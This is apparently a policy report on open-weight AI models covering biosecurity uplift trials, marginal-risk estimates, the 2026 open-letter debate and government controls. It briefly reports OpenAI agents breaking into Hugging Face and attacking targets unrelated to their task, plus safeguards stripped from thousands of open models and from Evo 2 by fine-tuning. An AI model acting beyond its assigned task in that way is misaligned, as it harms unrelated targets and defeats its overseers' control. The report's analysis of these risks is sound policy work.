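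The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to connect the separate tasks into one process or work in secret. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks or ask a friend for help. The trial used the best closed models of mid-2025. Open models usually lag behind closed ones, so the result is a fair guide to open models from around the beginning of 2026, but not to those available by December.

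Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected an outbreak caused by people to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These are only judgements, and the experts and forecasters had overestimated how well participants would do in the first trial, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

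### Models that design biology

Chatbots mostly explain what biologists already know, while biological design models work directly with DNA or proteins. Developers have released many of these models openly. The best known is Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its collaborators released its weights, code and training data in February 2025. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA and predicts the next letter much as a language model predicts the next token. Scientists can use it to judge which mutations are likely to cause disease, or to propose new sequences.

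Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses. This is like filtering the text a chatbot learns from, but it may be easier to undo because public databases already contain the genomes of most known viruses, whereas someone restoring a chatbot's missing knowledge has to find good explanatory text.

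Later tests found that the protection was partial. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The altered model was better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), by Wei, Che and colleagues, also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of what the developers had left out.

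A score of 0.6 falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus. But in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses are harmless to people and have very small genomes, and the team had the skills and equipment to test every candidate. For now, models like Evo 2 probably help trained biologists more than beginners, so trials with novices are a poor measure of the models' risk.

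AI agents could make such tools easier to use. Reflection AI also tested whether open models could plan how to assemble a long piece of DNA from shorter ones, a routine computer task in many laboratories. Of the 13 models, 11 solved all ten problems at least once. Somebody would still have to make the DNA and get it to work in living cells, which is where most of Active Site's novices failed.

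## The case for and against releasing weights

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to weigh the harm that release would add against what everyone else would gain. Evidence that an open model can break a browser's security, or help a novice answer virology questions, isn't enough to decide this. Someone who misuses the model might have got the same help from a closed model or a search engine, and far more people will use it for ordinary work.

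### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate the added harm, or marginal risk. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which support open models. An analyst takes six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attempt it, how, and with what resources.
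2. Estimate how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including Gopal and colleagues' exercise with Llama 2. An incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

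Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because hackers already had automated tools and a company running a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a defender doing the same. They knew of no evidence that criminals had automated this work with open models. But this was in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Anyone repeating the fourth step today would find much more evidence, because GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into working attacks.

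For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older AI methods. Open image generators made the problem worse because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. These models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading, though websites can still remove the images and the models fine-tuned to make them.

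AI-generated sexual images of children are still the best-documented harm from open weights. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, Casper cited an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people who generate these images prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results.

### Adding up the harm

Kapoor and colleagues don't give a formula, but their approach can be written as a sum over groups of possible attackers:

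added harm = Σ N × p × (s − b) × D

For each group, N is the number of people or teams in it and p is the chance that one of them tries in a given year. An attempt succeeds with probability s if the attacker has the open model and b if the attacker has only the best alternative. D is the damage from one success.

The table applies this to two groups of hackers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Amateurs | Professional teams |
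|---|---|---|
| Number in the group (N) | 200,000 | 50 |
| Chance that each tries in a year (p) | 1% | 80% |
| Success rate with the best alternative (b) | 1% | 70% |
| Success rate with the open model (s) | 3% | 71% |
| Damage per success (D) | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Extra successes per year | 40 | 0.4 |
| Added harm per year | $4 million | $2 million |

The professionals do far more damage overall, about $140 million a year before the release against $2 million for the amateurs. But they were already good at breaking in, so the model raises their success rate by only one percentage point, compared with two for the amateurs. The amateurs make 50 times as many attempts and do a fiftieth of the damage with each success, so those two differences cancel out. The release therefore adds twice as much harm through amateurs as through professionals, $4 million a year against $2 million. If the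 model raised the professionals' success rate by three points instead of one, they would add $6 million, more than the amateurs.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The formula holds p fixed, but a private copy with no company watching might encourage more people to try. If the share of amateurs who try doubled to 2%, amateurs would have 100 extra successes a year and add $10 million in damage. Defenders can also use the model. If they used it to cut the professionals' success rate to 68%, the release would prevent $4 million of damage by professionals, cancelling the $4 million that amateurs add in the table.

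With a contagious virus, an amateur's success could do as much damage as an expert's. If D were equal for both groups, only the number of extra successes would matter, and the amateurs in the table have a hundred times as many. The argument over biology is therefore largely about whether amateurs' success rate with a model is meaningfully above zero. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle this.

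### When every release looks small

Comparing each model with the best alternative can justify a series of releases that together do serious harm. Suppose that, in the example, ten developers release models one after another, each raising the amateurs' success rate by 0.2 points over the model before. Each release adds only $400,000 of damage a year, so every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together the releases add $4 million a year.

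In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a related criticism of OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had compared the model with existing ones, which the paper calls "a moving target", and had done so under its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

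The best reply to the objection is that Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. A developer can compare its model with the latest open release and also with a fixed point, such as the open models available at the start of 2024, to see how much risk has built up since then. The comparison with the latest release still matters, because withholding a model no more dangerous than those already public gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm.

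The reply solves the measurement problem, but knowing the total doesn't give any one developer a reason to stop. That would require a limit that applied to all developers, and Özcan and colleagues found in *Beyond the Binary* that developers had no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model.

The best alternative also depends on what rivals are about to do. If another company will publish an equally capable model in two months, releasing now brings the harm and the benefits forward by two months. Defenders might need those months to fix flaws. And if every developer assumes that a rival is about to release, each can use that assumption to justify releasing first.

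Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their framework is enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Getting the benefits in other ways

In 2023, Seger and colleagues asked how many of the benefits of openness a developer could provide without publishing the weights. They thought openness had so far done more good than harm, but that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release, at least at first. One reason was that they expected openness to favour attackers more with AI models than with ordinary software, whose flaws are easier to repair. They called this conclusion tentative.

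The table lists their main alternatives for letting outsiders test and study a model.

| Method | What outsiders can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release behind an API | Use larger versions of the model one at a time | The benefits arrive late, and competitors may take the market |
| Gated download | Run and fine-tune the model on their own machines, after vetting | A recipient may leak the files |
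| Research API | Fine-tune more freely than ordinary customers, on the developer's machines | The developer still sets the limits |
| Outside audit | Test the model before release, if selected | The developer may choose a friendly auditor |
| Safety bounty | Earn a reward for reporting a new failure | Testers may miss problems that they can't find through an API |

Staged release can also help predict what would happen if the developer published the weights. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages to prevent misuse, people will probably misuse the open version, because they can remove those safeguards.

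The other methods have a mixed record. Meta used a gated download for LLaMA, and the weights leaked within days. OpenAI ran a trial safety bounty for ChatGPT, with $20,000 of API credit in prizes. It drew over 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that OpenAI's own testers hadn't already noticed.

These are decent substitutes for openness for research or testing, although researchers need the developer's permission. They help much less if someone wants to keep data private or avoid depending on the developer, since the developer usually still runs the model. Seger and colleagues suggest spreading power more widely through democratic oversight of decisions about AI, which is much harder to set up than an API.

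### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent case for release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026 in an effort led by Nvidia and Microsoft. It came out a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had prompted US officials to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, shared the letter on X.

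The signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Organisations can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems, avoid dependence on one supplier, and keep control of their data. The signatories also say that more competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

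The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Another version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

Many of the signatories stand to make money from open models. Shepard points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if AI were used more widely. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run these models, and businesses that build products on AI want cheaper models. Interconnects, Mozilla and Reflection AI, which have published some of the evidence on open models, also signed.

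Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain this way, because both companies mainly sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that their signatures left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. But signing required little of them, because the letter asks governments not to restrict open weights and doesn't commit any company to publishing its own.

### What users gain

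Researchers have some of the clearest reasons to want weights. Closed developers regularly retire old models, so outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments on them. These developers' filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulating online behaviour that includes abuse. Qi and colleagues could re-test the TAR defence because its inventors had published the protected models. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Some studies need the training data as well as the weights, for example to find out whether a model exaggerates biases in that data.

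Open models offer privacy to organisations that handle confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, which can run the models on their own computers without sending patient or customer records to an AI company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing, although it finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible.

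Open models also limit what closed developers can charge. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* of being willing to pay ten times today's prices for AI, and worries that a few companies could charge that much if they didn't have to compete with free models. One enthusiast's willingness to pay is weak evidence about the whole market, but the basic economic argument is sound. Tech Policy Press, citing Mozilla's figures, reports that open models account for about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue.

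A customer with a copy of the weights can also keep using the same version for years. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos made this argument in June 2026, citing the overnight loss of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a warning. The customer still depends on a developer for the next model.

Defenders sometimes need open models because closed ones block their requests. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the company's questions triggered closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Developers of closed models could fix this by giving vetted defenders special access, but Hugging Face needed help during an attack, when it had little time to apply.

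### Whether open weights spread power

Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. She was also lead author on the 2023 paper that recommended withholding some models. Someone can value openness for this reason and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

A company that runs a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do for its users. More people are relying on AI for information and advice, and Kapoor and colleagues compare the influence this gives companies to that of social media platforms. When a model's weights are released, anyone who has them can change its behaviour, so more people get to decide what is acceptable. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that the people running the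 leading labs are mostly thoughtful but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, presents open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments.

Chatham House argues that only wider access to and use of AI can reduce the concentration of power. That may be true, but publishing weights is a small part of what this would take. The Decentralization Research Center found in October 2026 that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, although working alternatives existed elsewhere. More open models increase demand for chips, which may even strengthen Nvidia's position. NTIA, a US government agency, also notes that large technology companies grew dominant while relying on open-source software, and that investing in open models could lead to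 further concentration.

Scott (2026) makes a different objection to the July letter, which is that the public gets access to a company's product but no ownership and no real say in how companies build these systems. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can change that copy in almost any way but has no influence over what Z.ai trains next.

Open weights therefore spread power over how people use AI much more than power over who develops it. Power over use still matters, especially to people a closed company would refuse to serve. But it also gives more freedom to people the company has good reason to refuse.

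### The case for restraint

Anthropic answered the letter on 27 July with a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the model is open. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may add to that risk because developers can't easily guard them, monitor their use or withdraw them.

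Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with limits on chip sales and large-scale distillation.

Amodei disagrees with the letter on two main points. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. The slow vaccine rollout during the Covid-19 pandemic supports his claim about defence. The evidence for his claim about attack is much weaker, because no trial has shown that a model enables novices to complete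 the laboratory work.

Capabilities are also rising quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies should slow down because AI now does much of the work of building better AI. He also points to the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

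If that forecast is right, closed systems could reach this level between March and September 2027. Open models would follow between July 2027 and April 2028 if they stayed four to seven months behind. The company running a closed swarm could try to shut it down, but with open weights every user would have to do so. However, the forecast is one person's judgement, and the incident behind it involved a closed developer's own agents.

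*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes the opposite remedy, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow the race. The likely reason is that a company would earn less from a costly new model if competitors could sell it too. But Gold would exempt internal models, so companies could keep racing in private. Any dangerous abilities in a public model would also be available to everyone on the day it launched.

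Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. A company's interests are a good reason to check its claims against other evidence, but they don't make the claims false.

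Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on safeguards, has less at stake commercially and sees both benefits and risks in open release. In the talk, he said it was hard to overstate the benefits of spreading power and enabling safety research, and that these might be necessary for any good future with AI. But released models spread and can't be recalled or reliably monitored, and by the time of the talk people had removed the safeguards from about 7,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

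The talk's full title calls powerful open models "inevitable", and Casper proposes making them safer. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who had helped write the 2023 and 2024 papers with different emphases, joined Casper in writing the 2026 paper on unsolved technical problems. That paper adds that blame is hard to assign, because an open model may pass through many people in several countries before it does harm, and any of them could have introduced the dangerous behaviour.

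### Facts and values

Lambert began a lecture at Harvard in October by asking who should control AI and whether open technology platforms can be controlled at all. The first question is mainly about values and the second mainly about facts, but people often argue about them as if they were the same.

The two sides disagree on fewer facts than the fight over the letter suggests. The signatories accept that nobody can recall weights, and Amodei accepts that many open models do good. They disagree about how much a release helps attackers beyond their best alternative, and whether it helps defenders more. The answer may differ by field. Lambert and Saxe have a reasonable case that defenders can cope with open hacking models, but it doesn't carry over to biological viruses, which nobody can patch. So far, openness has helped researchers find flaws in safeguards more than it has helped them build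 better ones.

Developers can test some of these points before release, for example by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks and comparing novices who use it with novices who don't. They can't fully test how criminals and defenders will adapt. The decision to release the weights comes before that evidence exists, so it depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Supporters of a restriction would need evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Amodei would require developers to test capable models before releasing them. One reason to test first is that a developer can release a model later but can't take it back once it is released. This is a good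 argument for delaying release while there is something useful to learn or fix, but a weaker one for withholding a model indefinitely, because the people who would have used it go without its benefits for as long as it is withheld.

People could also agree on every number and still disagree about whether to release the weights. Suppose the release in the invented example adds $6 million of damage a year and gives other users $50 million of benefits. Someone who cares only about the total would publish the weights. Someone else might object that the victims never agreed to the risk and may get none of the benefits. A small chance of a pandemic makes agreement harder, because people differ on how far ordinary benefits can make up for a possible catastrophe.

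Some disagreements are about what kind of product AI should be, and measuring misuse more accurately would not settle them. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could mean "full AI communism", with AI as a public good rather than a market product. Bedor (2026) mocked the warning in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, saying that freely available AI sounded like a good thing.

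## What governments can regulate once weights are public

In 2023, Schneier and Waldo concluded that governments could only regulate how people use AI models or offer incentives to those building them. They added that even rules on use would work only for people who pay attention to the law.

This is mostly true of copies that people have already downloaded. But before anyone can misuse an open model, a developer has to train and publish it, a website usually has to store the files, and the user needs chips to run the model. Governments can act at each of these points. The main difficulty is that each government can reach only companies and people that operate in its territory or want to do business there.

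### Training

Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so a government can find most of those within its borders. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing involved:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × number of training tokens

GLM-5, which Z.ai later developed into GLM-5.2, uses about 40 billion weights for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 2,000 of them would need about 14 weeks to do this. A company would struggle to hide a training run of that size from a government that was looking for it.

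A government could require permits for training. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require them for "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as advanced and would have full access to developers' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Such a law could stop American companies, but not Chinese ones, from training dangerous models. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce against someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a gaming graphics card.

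Existing laws use computing thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. By the estimate above, GLM-5's pre-training was below both. Later training also counts and may have taken GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 over the European threshold, but the Californian threshold is about 15 times the computing used for GLM-5's pre-training. An efficiently trained model can therefore be very good at hacking and still fall below the thresholds. The European Commission can designate such a model individually as a systemic risk.

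Governments could also try to limit distillation. In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalising those who extract them illicitly. Anthropic has tightened its own defences and claims that outsiders can now extract 90 to 99% less of its models' reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). It wants other American providers to adopt similar measures, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

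### Testing before release

Tests can inform a release decision only if they happen before the weights are public. The US government's main arrangement for this is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

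California goes further by making some duties compulsory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about each new model when they release it and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers both open and closed models, but it doesn't let the state block a release, so a developer that discloses a danger in an open model and releases the model anyway may still have complied.

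China requires more than either. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They use this as evidence against the claim that regulation at home would hand the lead to an unregulated China, and it is a good example. But the reviews cover services offered to the Chinese public, and they did not prevent Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

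When a foreign developer doesn't cooperate, a government can test the model only after its public release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the US evaluator finished testing on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and published the results on 17 July. Such a test can tell defenders what to prepare for, but it can't keep the model from attackers.

### Publication

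A rule on publication has the advantage of applying to one company making one decision. The United States has considered such rules several times and mostly decided against them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the models then available. NTIA also wanted the government to develop the means to notice if the risks changed.

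In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models. It excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, so a company that needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. The rule made this exception because US export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of its requirements took effect.

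The administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, said that the choice between open and closed release was fundamentally up to the developer, and that the government should support open models. The June 2026 order did not change this policy.

#### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some requirements unless the models pose a systemic risk. A developer qualifies by publishing the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It then doesn't have to write the technical documentation required of other developers, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should meet the licence condition. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because the Commission's guidance rules out licences that require separate agreements from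 large commercial users.

If an open model poses a systemic risk, its developer loses the exemption. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, attack the model to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model usually takes on these duties only if they use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. For GLM-5, that would be more than 1.5 million hours on an H100. Almost everyone who removes a model's safeguards will use far less.

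The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give a company with European customers a strong reason to test a model before publishing it, but are less of a threat to a developer that posts files online and sells nothing in Europe. An order to withdraw an open model could remove it from official pages and European hosting services, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

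#### China's draft controls

China could do more than any other country to limit open weights because its developers publish the strongest ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported in September that Beijing was considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

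China's draft export rules cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' access to it through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

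The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. But even a simple licence would let officials delay or refuse publication of a new model on the list. That could matter a great deal, because the leading American open model is almost three months further behind closed models than the leading Chinese one. Washington can't get a similar result by restricting American developers, because their open models aren't the strongest.

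### Hosting sites

Most people download open weights from Hugging Face, an American company that the US government can regulate. Sharma writes that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Depending on its wording, the order could affect sites that store the files, cloud companies that run the models for customers, or both.

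Removing the files from major sites would stop many businesses and casual users but would do little against a determined person, as Meta found with LLaMA. Alibaba runs a large model-sharing site, ModelScope, in China, and people could still share the files by torrent.

Rules for companies that run models could be more useful, because these companies can see requests and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act on misuse. A government could require them to verify customers and look for signs of attacks. If it banned them from offering Chinese models, some attackers would move to foreign hosts or private machines, where American investigators would see less.

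### Chips and cloud computing

Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so governments can control them more easily than files. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still use restricted chips in data centres abroad, which a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to prevent. The House Select Committee on China says in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule blocks Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

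These export controls can make training the next open model slower and more expensive, but how much they have done so is disputed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, partly through more efficient methods. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that three years of restrictions may have sped up China's progress by forcing its developers to build cheaper models. The gap did narrow over that period, but that doesn't prove the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

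Chinese developers' shortage of good chips is a result of Chinese policy as well as US export controls. When the US approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, to increase demand for domestic chips.

Chip controls have almost no effect on people using a model that is already public. GLM-5.2 can run on a server with eight H100s, which a customer can rent by the hour. A government that watches for thousands of chips running for months will not notice someone renting eight for a weekend. A bipartisan bill from June 2026 would help cloud companies flag suspicious customers and report misuse by America's adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). The bill might catch a Chinese company training a model in secret, but a small criminal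 group running a public model would look much like any other customer.

### Use

Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, and Schneier and Waldo expected the law to remain effective in this area. The June 2026 order directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Such laws can deter people who live within reach of the police and have something to lose. They are much less effective against a criminal abroad whom investigators can't identify, and someone who runs a private copy of an open model leaves fewer records for investigators.

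Governments can also protect the likely targets of an attack. The same order sets up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI companies and operators of essential services to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. In biology, governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check the orders they receive for dangerous sequences. These measures are especially valuable once weights are public because they work the same way whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

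A government can most easily regulate its own use of a model. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works through government purchasing. The annual defence law of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed that it has far more power over closed models than over foreign open ones. On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every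 user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Washington had used export controls on chips before, but never on a model. The department worried that users could get past the models' safeguards against hacking. It did not need the new order's voluntary framework because it relied on older export powers, which the order left intact.

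Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore date the release to 13 June, while NIST and other sources give 16 June. The relevant date for open release is 16 June, four days after the withdrawal.

Other developers saw the same opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that on 14 June Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model that offered frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reported that the Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

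Graylin and Rosenwasser see the three releases as responses to American policy. That may be true of the marketing and perhaps the timing, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive. Foreign customers also couldn't replace the models they had lost. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, and the models Anthropic had withdrawn were much stronger. An attacker who switched to GLM-5.2 therefore got a weaker tool, so the episode doesn't prove that restricting a closed model is useless.

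A national restriction can only delay access to a capability when developers in other countries publish their models. By August, Z.ai had announced the much stronger GLM-5.3. A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders use it to repair software. But withdrawing Fable 5 also took it away from defenders, including American ones. The people most likely to look for a replacement were ordinary customers who needed to finish their work.

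The directive also hurt American research. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at US labs access to their own models, citing estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the share affected, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules don't treat as foreign. But even a smaller share would include many people whose job is to make the models safer.

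### Whether to ban Chinese open models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July turned a general worry about Chinese models into a debate about banning them. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering a ban to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. Officials had several tools in mind besides liability for hosting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and the Commerce Department could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms.

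Adding Moonshot to the Entity List could make it harder for the company to buy chips or software, but it wouldn't by itself make it illegal for an American to download Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found in mid-October that the administration had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, and that there was no general ban on their models.

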